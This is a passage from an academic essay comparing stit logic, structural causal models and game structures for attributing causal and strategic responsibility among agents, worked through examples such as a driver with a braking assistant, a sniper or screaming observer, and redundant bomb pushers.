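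Requiring that the action be unopposed on at least one history would exclude every group action whose parts oppose each other, since by monotonicity such an action is never unopposed. If two wrestlers crash through a window that neither would have broken alone, they would then not be responsible even as a pair.

Karimian, Khan and Lespérance (2026), in *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*, specify the effects of each combination of moves, including any interference, instead of using a list of oppositions. They then look for the smallest sets of actual moves that would still have produced the outcome if everyone else had made a "wait" move, which has no effects. If Beth's standing still counts as waiting, Alice's shot is sufficient by itself, so the smallest set doesn't include Beth's move.

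This method requires the modeller to decide what counts as waiting for each agent, but not which pairs of actions interfere. It can also change which actions count as causes. In the shop example, if Alice waits and waiting means leaving the door open, Carl can walk in without Beth's help. Beth's holding Alice is then not a cause, although it is one under Canavotto's but-for and NESS tests.

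## Turning structural causal models into models of choice

Sergot and Canavotto start from agents' choices and work towards causes. The third view instead starts from the equations of a causal model, marks some variables as agents' decisions and derives the choices from them. One attraction is that we can in principle test equations by experiment, unlike a list of oppositions.

An early project of this kind was Hendriks's (2019) master's thesis at Utrecht University, *Developing Stit Models For Causal Models*, which set out to interpret stit logic in terms of causal models. Hendriks noted that few people had studied how the two are related. The aim was a formal account of responsibility for use in AI, in which causal models would represent causation and stit logic would represent parts of responsibility that causal models cannot represent effectively.

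### Seeing to it in a causal model

Suppose that each agent controls one endogenous variable, whose possible values are the agent's options. We can call these the *agent variables*. The other endogenous variables describe the environment. For a group $G$, let $\vec{X}_G$ be the members' variables, $\vec{x}_G$ the values they actually have in the context $\vec{u}$, and $\vec{Y}$ the variables of all the other agents. We can then read stit directly off the equations, using a definition that does not come from the literature:

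$$(M,\vec{u}) \models [G\ \mathsf{cstit}]\varphi \ \text{ iff } \ (M,\vec{u}) \models [\vec{X}_G \leftarrow \vec{x}_G,\ \vec{Y} \leftarrow \vec{y}]\varphi \ \text{ for every setting } \vec{y} \text{ of } \vec{Y}$$

On this *direct reading*, $G$ guarantees $\varphi$ if, with the group's variables held at their actual values, $\varphi$ holds whatever values the other agents' variables take. The deliberative operator also requires that some combination of values for all the agent variables makes $\varphi$ false.

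In the bomb and shooting examples, the direct reading gives the same results as standard stit logic. Each combination of values for the agent variables corresponds to one square of the earlier tables. The independence of agents holds automatically because an intervention can set these variables to any combination of values.

The but-for test changes the group's variables and leaves everyone else's equations in force, while the direct reading keeps the group's values and overrides everyone else's equations. Leaving Ruth's equation in force is the same as assuming that she does what she actually did if no agent reacts to another, but not if agents do react to one another.

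The direct reading also holds the context fixed, so it treats chance outcomes as settled. In Sergot's vase example, the weather would be an exogenous variable. Given that it rains, the vase that agent $a$ carries out gets wet whatever $b$ does, so on the direct reading $a$ sees to it that the vase gets wet. In standard stit logic $a$ does not, because it might not have rained. To get the stit result from a causal model, we would have to let the weather vary along with the other agents' variables, while keeping fixed any exogenous variables that describe the past. The equations do not show which exogenous variables describe the past.

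### From equations to a game

Kerkhove (2023) introduced a more elaborate translation in *A Transition System for Causality and Strategic Responsibility* and developed it with colleagues in their 2025 paper. The translation turns a causal model into a *concurrent game structure*, a graph of states in which the joint moves of all the agents determine each transition. Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman had used such structures for alternating-time temporal logic, a logic of what groups can achieve over time.

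A concurrent game structure is a tuple $\langle N, Q, d, \delta, \Pi, \pi\rangle$. $N$ is the number of agents, $Q$ is a finite set of states, and $d_a(q)$ gives the moves available to agent $a$ in state $q$. If the agents make the moves $j_1, \ldots, j_N$ in $q$, the next state is $\delta(q, j_1, \ldots, j_N)$. $\Pi$ is a set of basic propositions, and $\pi(q)$ contains those that are true in $q$. A *strategy* for an agent assigns a move to every finite sequence of states, so the move may depend on all the states visited so far.

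Kerkhove and colleagues illustrate the translation with a car that a human driver and a driving assistant control together. A detector tells the assistant whether there is an obstacle ahead. All the variables are either 1 or 0, and the equations are

$$O := U_O, \qquad Att := U_{Att}, \qquad HD := \neg O \vee (O \wedge \neg Att),$$

$$ODS := O, \qquad DA := HD \wedge \neg ODS, \qquad Col := DA \wedge HD \wedge O.$$

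$O$ is 1 if there is an obstacle, and $Att$ is 1 if the driver is paying attention. $HD$ is 1 if the driver keeps driving and 0 if the driver brakes, and $DA$ is 1 if the assistant keeps driving and 0 if it brakes. $ODS$ is 1 if the detector signals an obstacle, and $Col$ is 1 if there is a collision. The driver brakes only when they notice an obstacle. The assistant brakes if the detector signals an obstacle or the driver brakes. There is a collision only if there is an obstacle and neither the driver nor the assistant brakes. Under these equations, the driver can stop the car but can't keep it moving once the assistant brakes, although in the informal story the driver can always take full control.

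Suppose there is an obstacle and the driver is distracted. The driver keeps driving, the detector sends a signal, the assistant brakes, and there is no collision.

To build the game, we put the variables in order. A first-level variable depends only on exogenous variables, a second-level variable depends on at least one first-level variable and nothing higher, and so on. $O$ and $Att$ are at the first level, $HD$ and $ODS$ at the second, $DA$ at the third and $Col$ at the fourth. The agents' *ranks* follow the order of their variables' levels. The driver and the detector have rank 1 and move simultaneously, and the assistant has rank 2 and moves after them. At any other step, an agent has only a dummy move that does nothing. An environment variable's rank depends on which agents have moved before its value is final, so $O$ and $Att$ have rank 0 and $Col$ has rank 2.

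The game has one starting state. After each step, it has one state for every combination of moves so far. The car's game therefore has $1 + 4 + 8 = 13$ states, which form a tree.

| Moves of the driver and the detector | If the assistant brakes | If the assistant keeps driving |
|---|---|---|
| Driver brakes, no signal | no collision | no collision |
| Driver brakes, signal | no collision | no collision |
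| Driver keeps driving, no signal | no collision | collision |
| Driver keeps driving, signal | no collision (actual) | collision |

Every move is an intervention on the original model. If the driver keeps driving and the detector stays silent, the next state contains whatever is true in $M_{HD \leftarrow 1,\, ODS \leftarrow 0}$ in the same context. Later moves add interventions without undoing earlier ones.

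States in the middle of the game can therefore contain events that depend on moves not yet made. In $M_{HD \leftarrow 1,\, ODS \leftarrow 0}$ the assistant keeps driving and the car crashes, so this middle state already contains a collision, although the assistant has yet to move. The collision is a forecast of what will happen if the assistant follows its equation. If the assistant brakes instead, the next state contains no collision. Kerkhove and colleagues prove that a variable's value cannot change once the game has reached the variable's rank, so the final states contain no forecasts.

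The number of states is at most twice the number of combinations of agents' moves. It grows linearly with the size of the model if we write out every equation as a complete table, but those tables grow exponentially with the number of variables. Twenty agents with two options each give more than a million final states.

### Causes as strategies

Researchers who use causal models usually hold agents responsible for what they caused, while those who use game structures often hold a group responsible if it had a strategy to prevent the outcome. Kerkhove and colleagues connect these approaches. They define a *causal strategy profile*, $F_M$, in which every agent follows its equation, given the moves that other agents have already made. In the car example, the driver keeps driving and the detector sends a signal under $F_M$. The assistant then keeps driving only if the driver has kept driving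 and there has been no signal.

Their main lemma covers departures from this profile. If the agents with variables $\vec{X}$ make the moves $\vec{x}$ and everyone else follows $F_M$, the game ends in a state with exactly the same facts as $M_{\vec{X} \leftarrow \vec{x}}$ in the original context.

The proof is by induction on rank. Environment variables of rank 0 depend on no agent, so they have the same values in the game and in the model. Suppose the values agree up to some rank, and consider an agent of the next rank. If the agent departs from the profile, its variable gets its value from $\vec{x}$ in both the game and the model. Otherwise its equation determines its move from the values of earlier variables, which already agree. The environment variables that come next also follow their equations, so they agree as well.

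The result for but-for causes follows from this lemma. If some other setting $\vec{x}'$ of a group's variables would have made $\varphi$ false, then the group has a strategy for avoiding $\varphi$, which is to make the moves $\vec{x}'$ while everyone else follows $F_M$. Conversely, if the group has such a strategy, we can read a suitable $\vec{x}'$ off the final state it leads to.

In the car example, the detector could have stayed silent. The distracted driver would then have kept driving, as would the assistant because it had no signal, and the car would have crashed. The assistant could also have brought about a crash by ignoring the signal. So the detector's signal and the assistant's braking are both but-for causes of the car avoiding a collision. The driver's failure to brake is not a but-for cause, since braking would also have prevented a collision.

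These strategies rely on the other agents following their equations. Logics of strategic ability usually require a strategy to work whatever the others do. By that standard, neither the detector nor the assistant could have forced a collision, because the driver could have braked. The smallest group that could have forced one consists of the driver and the assistant. The theorem therefore connects causation with a weak kind of ability that depends on how the other agents are disposed to act.

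The theorem extends to Halpern's modified definition, which lets us freeze some variables $\vec{W}$ at their actual values. We freeze them first and then build the game from the resulting model. Kerkhove and colleagues point out that this does not help find causes, because one must already know which variables to freeze.

If all the frozen variables belong to agents, we can use the original game and add those agents to the group. Suppose Ruth presses her button only if Paul does not press his, so that $R := \neg P$ and $E := P \vee R$. Paul presses, Ruth does not, and the bomb explodes. Paul could not have avoided the explosion alone, because Ruth would then have pressed, but together they could have avoided it by not pressing. To find the cause, we compare this joint strategy with what actually happened. Paul's move is different and Ruth's is the same, so Paul's pressing is the cause, and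 $R$ is the variable we have to freeze.

Kerkhove and colleagues state their results as equivalences, but the direction from strategies to causes needs a further condition. The driver and the assistant have a joint strategy for a collision, in which both keep driving. The stated result would then make their joint action a cause of there being no collision. But the assistant's braking is a cause on its own, so the joint action violates AC3, the clause that requires causes to be minimal. The proofs cover only the first two clauses of Halpern's definition.

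The equivalence holds if we require that no smaller group has a strategy in any game that we could build by freezing variables at their actual values. Requiring this only in the same game is too weak. For example, when Paul's button cuts the wire from Ruth's, the two could have avoided the bomb's explosion together, but neither could have alone. Their joint action is still not a cause under the modified definition, because Paul's pressing his button is already a cause on its own when we freeze the current from Ruth's button. The direction from causes to strategies holds as it stands.

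The construction covers one context at a time, so someone who does not know whether the driver was distracted must build a separate game for each possibility. It also requires deterministic equations without feedback. Kerkhove and colleagues are less strict about the rule that each agent controls one variable, which they adopted to simplify the presentation.

### Who prevented the collision?

The direct reading gives a different answer from the but-for test. If the assistant brakes, there is no collision whatever the driver and the detector do, so the assistant sees to it that there is no collision. The detector does not see to this by sending a signal, because under the direct reading the assistant can ignore the signal and there could still be a collision.

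| | But-for cause of no collision | Could have forced a collision | Sees to it that there is no collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | no | no | no |
| Detector | yes | no | no |
| Assistant | yes | no | yes |
| Driver and assistant together | no | yes | yes |

The detector does not count as contributing under Sergot's definition either. If we apply the definition to the direct reading, the only minimal group that guarantees the outcome is the assistant alone, so the detector has the same status as a bystander at the side of the road.

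Earlier, every but-for cause passed the NESS test as long as the agents' choices together guaranteed the outcome. That result depended on the assumption that changing one agent's choice leaves the others' choices unchanged. The assumption fails in the car example, because the assistant would have acted differently without the signal. If we hold the assistant's braking fixed, the signal makes no difference to the outcome.

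An engineer investigating the incident would probably want to credit the detector. It is reasonable to ask whose action was enough by itself to keep the car safe, and we can use the direct reading to find out, but that reading leaves out the equation that made the signal useful.

### Stit logic on game structures

Instead of the direct reading, one could evaluate stit formulas on the game itself. Boudou and Lorini (2018) gave the necessary truth conditions in *Concurrent Game Structures for Temporal STIT Logic*. They wanted to make stit logic more accessible to AI researchers, who tend to know game structures better than moments and histories.

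This version replaces histories with *traces*, which are infinite sequences in which states alternate with the joint moves that lead from one state to the next. Two traces are equivalent for a group $J$ if they start in the same state and the members of $J$ make the same first moves. The formula $[J]\varphi$ is true on a trace if $\varphi$ is true on every trace equivalent to it for $J$. The independence of agents is a condition on the structure that requires a combination of moves to lead to a next state whenever each agent's move is available in the current one.

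In an ordinary game structure, the joint move of all the agents leads to one next state. In a stit tree, a joint move can leave several next states open, for example because it might or might not rain. Boudou and Lorini therefore also allow joint moves with several possible results. They prove that the same formulas are satisfiable on these more general structures as on stit trees with discrete time.

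A game built from a causal model meets Boudou and Lorini's conditions. Its final states loop back to themselves, so its traces are infinite, and every combination of available moves leads to a state. Nobody appears to have combined the two constructions, although doing so for the car takes little work.

At the start of the car's game, the driver and the detector have real choices and the assistant has only a dummy move. Even all three together do not see to it that there will be no collision two steps later, because their first moves leave the assistant free to keep driving. At the second step, the assistant brakes, which guarantees that there is no collision, and there would have been one if it had kept driving. So the assistant alone sees to it that there is no collision, as on the direct reading.

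The two methods disagree if the driver is paying attention. In that case, the driver brakes, the detector sends a signal and the assistant brakes too. On the direct reading, the driver and the assistant each see to it that there is no collision, because either one's braking is sufficient. In the game, the driver's braking at the first step rules out a collision before the assistant moves, so only the driver sees to it that there is none. Neither one's braking is a but-for cause. Under the modified definition, the driver's braking is part of a cause, together with either the signal or the assistant's braking.

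The game makes the verdict depend on the order of moves, which the equations only partly determine. Kerkhove and colleagues note that any ranking works for their results, provided that every variable has a lower rank than the variables it influences. We could rank Paul before Ruth, since neither influences the other. Ruth would then press when the explosion was already settled, and only Paul would see to it that the explosion happens. Ranking Ruth first would reverse this. The choice between these rankings changes the stit verdicts but not the results about causes.

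The standard ranking does not avoid the problem. Suppose Ruth presses because a lamp lights up, while Paul's pressing depends only on exogenous variables. The lamp puts Ruth's variable one level above Paul's, so she moves after him, even though nothing he does affects her or the lamp. A version of stit logic for these games would need a ranking in which one agent moves after another only if the later agent can react to the earlier one. Such a ranking may not always exist. If Ruth reacts to Paul, and a third person neither reacts to them nor affects them, the third person should move at the same time as both, which is impossible because Ruth moves after Paul.

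### Choosing how to react

In the games of Kerkhove and colleagues, agents choose values for their variables. In *Dynamics of Causal Dependencies in Multi-agent Settings*, by Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, each state of the game is a causal model in which an agent can keep its equation or replace it with a constant. The three agents in the car example have three options each at the start, and the full game has 27 states.

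Two states can contain the same facts but have different equations. For example, the assistant brakes because of the signal in the original model, but brakes regardless of the signal in $M_{DA \leftarrow 0}$. Agents who have replaced their equations with constants cannot restore them with any of these moves. Gladyshev and colleagues therefore add more general interventions that let agents create new dependencies on one another. These are meant for modelling organisations, such as a bank where a loan officer's decision depends on a manager's.

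Gladyshev and colleagues cite Boudou and Lorini's semantics as related work, but do not interpret stit formulas on their own structures. Interpreting them there changes the verdict on the car. Suppose all three agents keep their equations. The assistant alone no longer guarantees that there is no collision, since it would keep driving if someone switched off the detector and the driver did not brake. The detector alone doesn't guarantee it either, because the assistant could switch to driving on regardless. But if both keep their equations, the obstacle triggers a signal that makes the assistant brake, and there is no collision whatever the driver does. The pair is the only minimal group that guarantees the outcome, so the detector is now a contributor.

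The difference comes from what we count as the assistant's choice. The assistant needs no help if its choice is to brake, but it needs the signal if its choice is to brake when there is a signal.

*Causal games* also separate what agents do from how they decide. In these games, some variables of a causal model are decisions and others are payoffs. The agents' policies, rather than equations, determine the values of the decision variables. Lewis Hammond and colleagues studied causal games in 2023. According to Kerkhove and colleagues, Hammond's group translates a causal model into a multi-agent influence diagram, a graph with decision and payoff variables, mainly to study which outcomes are rational. Kerkhove and colleagues say that one could also add payoffs to their own game structures, but they focus on what groups can do.

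*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines actual causes in closely related models relative to a given set of policies. It restates Halpern's modified definition so that the variables' actual and counterfactual values depend on the agents' policies. In the car, the detector's signal is a cause if the assistant's policy is to follow its equation, but not if the policy is always to brake, even though all three agents do the same things in both cases. The direct reading treats the two cases alike because it depends only on what the agents do.

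In 2021, Christel Baier, Florian Funke and Rupak Majumdar translated causal models into extensive form games, a kind of game tree used in economics. Kerkhove and colleagues describe this as the closest approach to their own, but say that it does not distinguish agents' decisions from facts about the environment, such as the obstacle, and that it relates strategies only to but-for causes.

Karimian and colleagues also study causes and strategies in a single game structure, but they build it from an action theory, which specifies when each move is possible and what it changes. In one of their examples, two killers each put half a lethal dose of poison in a drink. A waiter serves it, and a guard who could have intervened does nothing. If the waiter had not served the drink, one of the killers would have. They conclude that the waiter causally contributed to the attempted murder but was not strategically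 responsible for it, because the waiter could not have prevented it given the others' strategies. The guard, in their analysis, was strategically responsible because the guard could have prevented it, but did not causally contribute.

If we describe the same events with equations, the guard's inaction is a but-for cause, because the guard could have prevented the attempt while everyone else followed their equations. The waiter's serving the drink is also a cause if we hold fixed that the killer does not serve it. So the theorem of Kerkhove and colleagues does not conflict with the finding that causal and strategic responsibility can differ. Karimian and colleagues require a cause to help produce the outcome, whereas Halpern's definition requires only that changing the cause could have prevented the outcome.

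The direct reading and the games of Kerkhove and colleagues both allow the assistant to keep driving no matter what signal it receives, which may be too generous. Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield (2026) warn that claims about responsibility can be formally valid in a model and still rely on alternatives that are procedurally impossible. To avoid this, they keep the structural causal model but restrict which counterfactual alternatives are admissible.

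Suppose the car's wiring makes it impossible for the assistant to keep driving after a signal. If we exclude combinations of a signal and continued driving from the direct reading, the signal guarantees no collision, so the detector now sees to it that there is none. But the agents are then no longer independent, because the detector's move can remove one of the assistant's options.

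## When one agent's choice depends on another's

The three views differ first on whether agents must be independent. John Horty's formulation requires that each agent be able to perform any of its available actions, whatever the others do at that moment. Canavotto's logic keeps this condition and Sergot rejects it. A causal model does not need it, because its equations can make one agent's action depend on another's.

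### Why choices should be independent

Sergot quotes two reasons for the condition. Xu's is that a possible choice must be a real alternative for the agent, so bringing it about must be "exclusively up to the agent". If Beth could knock Alice's arm only when Carl let her, knocking it would not be up to Beth, so we should not list it among her choices.

Belnap and Perloff hold that one agent's options can depend on another agent's choice only if that choice lies in the causal past of those options. Two choices made at the same moment are not in each other's causal past, so neither can restrict the other.

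Independence implies that no agent can see to it that another agent sees to something. Suppose that $[i][j]\varphi$ is true at $m/h$, so that $i$ guarantees that $j$ guarantees $\varphi$. For any history $h'$ through $m$, independence ensures that some history $h''$ lies in both $i$'s cell at $h$ and $j$'s cell at $h'$. Since $h''$ is in $i$'s cell, $[j]\varphi$ is true at $m/h''$, so $\varphi$ is true throughout $j$'s cell at $h'$, including on $h'$ itself. Since this holds for every $h'$ through $m$, $\varphi$ was already settled, and neither agent saw to it in the deliberative sense.

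Belnap and Perloff prove a similar result for an older stit operator. They report Brian Chellas's view that it would be bizarre to deny that one agent can see to it that another sees to something. They agree that people talk this way, but suggest that they mean something else. When Queen Anne orders d'Artagnan to retrieve her diamond tags, she sees to it that he is *obliged* to retrieve them. When Cardinal Richelieu pressures Monsieur Bonacieux, he sees to it that Bonacieux *either* agrees to spy on his wife *or* goes back to his cell. These readings work for orders and threats, but not for cases where one person makes another jump by screaming.

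### The sniper and the screamer

In Sergot's counterexample, a man stands on top of a high building and may jump or not. We can suppose that the fall would certainly kill him. In one version, a sniper can shoot him, but only if he jumps. In another, an observer replaces the sniper and may scream in alarm if the man jumps, but not otherwise. Both versions allow the same three joint actions.

| | The other person shoots or screams | The other person does nothing |
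|---|---|---|
| The man jumps | he dies (actual) | he dies |
| The man stays put | impossible | he lives |

Independence rules out this table because one square contains no history. If we drop independence but keep the definition of deliberative stit, the observer sees to it that the man dies. Her cell is the left-hand column, which contains only the actual history. He dies on that history, and his death was not settled, because he could have stayed put.

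She sees to everything that happens on that history and was not already settled, including that he jumps and even that he sees to his own death. This is because the scream is a perfect sign that he has jumped, and the stit operator does not distinguish signs of an outcome from its causes.

The "could" operator, which expresses what a group could have ensured with everyone else's choices fixed, does no better. If we hold the scream fixed, there is no history on which the man stays put, so he could not have avoided his death. The smallest group that could have avoided it is the man and the observer together.

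In a third version, the man reacts to the observer. He may jump without a scream, but a scream always makes him jump. The table is the same, but now it seems right to say that the observer brought about his death. So no definition that uses only the table can give the right answer for both screams.

A defender of independence can reply that the table is not a proper stit model. But similar cases have led other logicians to drop the condition. Li and Ju (2024), in *A minimal coalition logic*, study what groups can ensure. They call an action *conditionally available* if an agent's ability to perform it depends on what others do at the same time. The scream is conditionally available. *Seven kinds of equivalent models for generalized coalition logics* (2025) lists Lambèr Royakkers and Jesse Hughes among the earlier critics of independence.

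Without the condition, we lose a principle about combining abilities. With $\Diamond$ for "on some history through this moment", the principle is

$$(\Diamond[i]\varphi \wedge \Diamond[j]\psi) \rightarrow \Diamond([i]\varphi \wedge [j]\psi).$$

The man can ensure that he lives, and the observer can ensure that there is a scream, but no history has both. *The Lattice of Coalition Logics between MCL and CL* (2026) constructs games in which the agents always have some joint action available and every joint action has exactly one result, yet a principle of this kind fails. The principle therefore does not follow from those two weaker assumptions.

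### Splitting the moment

The most natural defence of independence is to say that the observer reacts after the man jumps. Sergot tries this by dividing the moment into two steps. First the man jumps or stays put, and then, if he has jumped, the observer screams or stays silent. Only one person has a choice at each step, so independence holds. The man sees to his own death at the first step. By the second step his death is settled, so the observer does not see to it.

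If the scream makes him jump, we reverse the order and put the scream first. The observer's scream then guarantees his death while it is still open whether he dies, and by the time he jumps he has no alternative. Both verdicts on the screams are now right. The sniper does not see to the death, because it is already settled when the sniper fires.

This works only if the model's steps are fine enough. Suppose the observer screams when she sees the man bend his knees, just before his feet leave the edge. If the model has a step for the jump but none for the earlier moment when he commits to it, the scream comes before the jump and again seems to guarantee his death. So the modeller has to know what she was reacting to before drawing the tree.

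We can also keep independence by treating choices as policies, much as agents in the games of Gladyshev and colleagues can keep their equations. The observer then chooses between screaming if the man jumps and staying silent whatever he does. Either policy is compatible with either of his choices, so the table has no gap. If she adopts the first policy and he stays put, he lives, so her choice does not guarantee his death.

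The man who reacts to the scream can either jump whatever happens or jump only if he hears a scream. If the observer screams, he dies under both policies, so she sees to his death. Modelling the choices as policies gives the same answers as modelling them as successive steps, but the modeller must again decide who reacts to whom.

Two agents' choices can depend on each other without either agent reacting to the other. In another of Sergot's examples, two people are in a room and either can leave, but not both at once, perhaps because the doorway is too narrow. Splitting the moment into successive steps would force us to decide who moves first, even if both set off together. Assigning each person a policy does not work either, because if each leaves only when the other stays, the policies do not determine who leaves.

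We could instead say that each person chooses whether to *try* to leave, since both can try at once. *Completeness of coalition logics with seriality, independence of agents, or determinism* (2024) credits Sergot with observing that independence holds for attempts. The modeller must then say what happens when both try. For example, they might get stuck, or the stronger one might get through.

Sergot concludes that temporal refinement does not solve every case. We sometimes treat successive actions as simultaneous, and Sergot thinks that independence is then unwanted. For instance, a model of a busy junction may treat two drivers' manoeuvres as one step, even though one driver reacts to the other within that step.

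### Holding fixed only what does not depend on the agent

Sergot's other suggestion keeps the three histories but changes the "could" test. Instead of holding everyone else's actions fixed, we fix only those that do not causally depend on the group $G$. If $F$ is the set of agents who perform those actions, $G$ could have ensured $\varphi$ when

$$\langle F\rangle[F \cup G]\varphi$$

is true. If the observer reacts to the man, her scream depends on what he does, so we do not hold it fixed when we ask what he could have done. Then $F$ is empty, and he could have ensured that he lived by staying put. His jump does not depend on her, so we do hold it fixed when we ask about her, and he dies whether or not she screams. The man alone is responsible, which is the right answer.

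If the man reacts to the observer, neither of them could have ensured alone that he lived. He jumps if she screams, and he might still have jumped if she had stayed silent. Together they could have ensured that he lived, by her staying silent and his staying put, so the test holds them jointly responsible. Splitting the moment gives a different answer because the test depends on who could have prevented his death, and her silence would not have guaranteed that he lived.

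Sergot says this might work but does not fit the semantics of stit, because a stit model does not include information about which actions depend on which. The modeller would have to add it, just as the modeller adds a list of oppositions in Canavotto's approach.

### Does the opposing relation help?

The opposing relation belongs to a logic that still assumes independence. Canavotto acknowledges that this assumption rules out any non-trivial representation of one agent making another do something.

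To use the logic here, we have to fill the empty square by adding a history on which the observer screams but the man stays put and lives. Nothing opposes her scream, so his death is not an expected result of it, and she is not responsible. The man is both strongly and plainly responsible. These verdicts are right for the case where the observer screams in reaction to the jump.

The extra history, not the opposing relation, clears her of responsibility. If we removed independence from the logic and kept the original three histories, she would be responsible, since her scream would count as a sufficient condition for the death.

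Under the logic, the observer whose scream makes the man jump is also not responsible for his death, because he can ignore the scream in the added history. Listing his staying put as opposing her scream would make her potentially responsible, because his death would then be an expected result of the scream. She would still be neither strongly nor plainly responsible, because his jump is enough for the death by itself and he would die if he jumped without a scream.

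### Writing the equations

A causal model can explicitly represent which agent's choice depends on the other's. Let $J$ be 1 if the man jumps, $S$ be 1 if the other person shoots or screams, and $D$ be 1 if he dies. The exogenous variables $U_J$ and $U_S$ describe what the two people are inclined to do.

| | Jump | Shot or scream | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sniper | $J := U_J$ | $S := J \wedge U_S$ | $D := J \vee S$ |
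| Observer reacts to the jump | $J := U_J$ | $S := J \wedge U_S$ | $D := J$ |
| Man reacts to the scream | $J := S \vee U_J$ | $S := U_S$ | $D := J$ |

All three models allow only the combinations of $J$ and $S$ in the earlier table, but they respond differently to interventions. If the observer reacts to the jump, setting $S$ to 0 changes neither $J$ nor $D$. The scream is therefore not a cause of the death under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, whatever other variables we freeze. The jump is a cause, because setting $J$ to 0 changes $D$ to 0.

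If the man reacts to the scream and would not otherwise have jumped, $U_J$ is 0. Setting $S$ to 0 then makes both $J$ and $D$ 0, so the scream is a but-for cause of his death. If he would have jumped anyway, the scream is not a but-for cause. The table of choices does not distinguish between these two cases.

The equations also distinguish the sniper from the observer who reacts to the jump. If we set $S$ to 1 and $J$ to 0, the man dies in the sniper's model and lives in the observer's. These outcomes belong in the empty square. The direct reading of stit in a causal model holds the agent's variable fixed and varies everyone else's, so on this reading the sniper sees to the death and the observer does not.

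The next table shows whether each method holds the sniper or the observer individually responsible for the death. For the opposing logic, I use plain responsibility and fill in the empty square the same way.

| | Sniper | Observer reacts to the jump | Man reacts to the scream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative stit, three histories | yes | yes | yes |
| Successive steps, or policies | no | no | yes |
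| "Could", fixing only independent actions | no | no | only jointly with the man |
| Opposing logic | yes | no | no |
| But-for test in the causal model | no | no | yes, unless he would have jumped anyway |

The verdict on the sniper is debatable, because the fall would have killed the man anyway and these variables do not record whether the bullet or the fall killed him. The verdicts on the screams are clearer. Successive steps, policies and the causal but-for test all distinguish between the screams correctly, and all three require the modeller to specify who reacts to whom.

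### What an agent could feasibly have done

One drawback of the causal model is that an intervention can make agents do things they could not or would not have done. When the man reacts to the scream, setting $J$ to 0 makes his jump a but-for cause of his death, because he would have lived if he had stayed put. But if the jump was a reflex, he could not have stayed put once he heard the scream, and Xu would say that staying put was not one of his choices.

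Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield, in *A Resource-Aware Structural Causal Semantics for Feasibility Analysis of Counterfactuals*, call this mismatch the *intervention–feasibility gap*. In one of their examples, a person can abort a process if an alarm appears and there is enough time to respond. Let $A$ stand for the alarm, $T$ for enough time, $H$ for aborting and $B$ for the bad outcome. The equations are $H := A \wedge T$ and $B := \neg H$. The alarm appears but there is too little time to respond, so $A$ is 1, $T$ is 0 and the bad outcome follows. The person could not have aborted in time, but setting $H$ to 1 would prevent the bad outcome, which wrongly suggests that the person could have prevented it. We should instead ask why the response window was so short.

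To fix this, they add a description of what each agent can do. Each agent controls certain variables and can set each one at most once. Each action of setting a variable has a cost, which may be zero, and a *gate*, which is open or closed depending on the context, what the agent observes, the resources available and what agents have already done. An agent could have prevented an outcome only if the agent has enough resources for a sequence of actions with open gates that leads to an intervened model in which the outcome does not occur.

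We can apply this to the scream that makes the man jump, where the man controls $J$ and the observer controls $S$. If the gate for staying put is closed when he hears a scream, he could not have prevented his death. The observer could have prevented it by staying silent, provided that he would not have jumped anyway. If instead she screams in reaction to the jump, his gate is open and he could have prevented his death, but she could not have.

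The same method applies to groups. Chakraborty and colleagues describe a system that pauses only if at least $k$ of $n$ people approve. An ordinary intervention can set the system to "paused", but nobody controls that variable. If $k$ is greater than 1, no individual could have prevented a loss by pausing the system, but any $k$ of the $n$ people could have if they had the resources and the approval period was still open.

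Chakraborty and colleagues prove that if every action on an agent's variables is free and its gate is always open, the agent can feasibly achieve exactly what ordinary interventions on those variables can achieve. Their account therefore extends the usual one, and the two agree when actions are not limited in these ways.

To set the gates, the modeller still needs evidence about people's abilities as well as about how they in fact respond. The equation $S := J \wedge U_S$ is the same whether the observer screams by reflex or decides to scream, so we cannot tell from it whether she could have stayed silent. We also cannot close the gate for everything that an agent *would* not do. In a deterministic model, the context and the equations already determine what everyone does, so nobody could then have done anything else.

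### What would settle the dispute

We could test whether the man is reacting to the observer's scream by preventing her from screaming. If he then sometimes stays put when he would otherwise have jumped, he was reacting to her, but not if silencing her never affects whether he jumps. Watching more jumps would not tell us this, because a scream never occurs without a jump, whether or not he is reacting to her. The experiment would settle who is responsible in a particular case, but not whether independence is true of choices in general.

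A counterexample to independence as Belnap, Perloff and Xu understand it would need two real choices at exactly the same moment, each possible alone but impossible together, with no earlier event to explain why. This would be like the "funny business" Belnap describes for chance events. The examples here are not like that, because the observer and the man each hear or see something before reacting, and the two people in the room can both try to leave. So these examples leave open whether independence holds at the finest level of description.

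Sergot's examples do count against requiring independent choices in every useful model, because models often group several actions into one step, and the choices in such a step need not be independent. Defending these simpler models would require showing that, with a record of who depends on whom, they always give the same verdicts as more detailed models with independent choices. Sergot's revised "could" test is a first attempt at using such a record, but Sergot says only that it might work. The narrow doorway example would be a harder test than the screams example, because neither person depends on the other in a way that determines who should go first.

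## Redundant, pre-empted and omitted causes

The three views also disagree about which actions count when an outcome had more causes than it needed, or when somebody could have prevented it and did nothing. Four cases show the differences. The three familiar ones are the bomb that either Paul or Ruth can set off alone, the shooting in which Beth could have knocked Alice's arm, and Sergot's bomb, which needs only two of three people to push, when all three do. In the fourth, a standard case in the literature on causation, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters the bottle, but Billy's would have shattered it otherwise.

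| | Sees to it (dstit) | Contributor | Plain responsibility | Strong responsibility | But-for cause | Modified Halpern-Pearl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul or Ruth | yes | yes | yes | no | no | part of a cause |
| Each of the three pushers | no | yes | no | no | no | part of a cause |
| Suzy | yes | yes | yes | no | no | cause |
| Billy | yes | yes | yes | no | no | not even part of one |
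| Alice | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | cause |
| Beth | no | yes | no | no | yes | cause |

The last column assumes a causal model that records whose rock hit the bottle. Without that record, Suzy and Billy would each be part of a cause, as Paul and Ruth are.

### More causes than necessary

No single one of the three pushers sees to the explosion, because the bomb would not have exploded if the other two had held off. The explosion is also not an expected result of one person's push, because nothing opposes pushing and we must check every history on which that person pushes, including those where the other two hold off. This rules out plain and strong responsibility. Nor is any one push a but-for cause, because the other two were enough. All three pushers are still contributors, because each pair strictly sees to the explosion.

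Preventing the explosion requires changing two of the three pushes. Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, each pair of pushes is therefore a cause, and each push is part of two causes.

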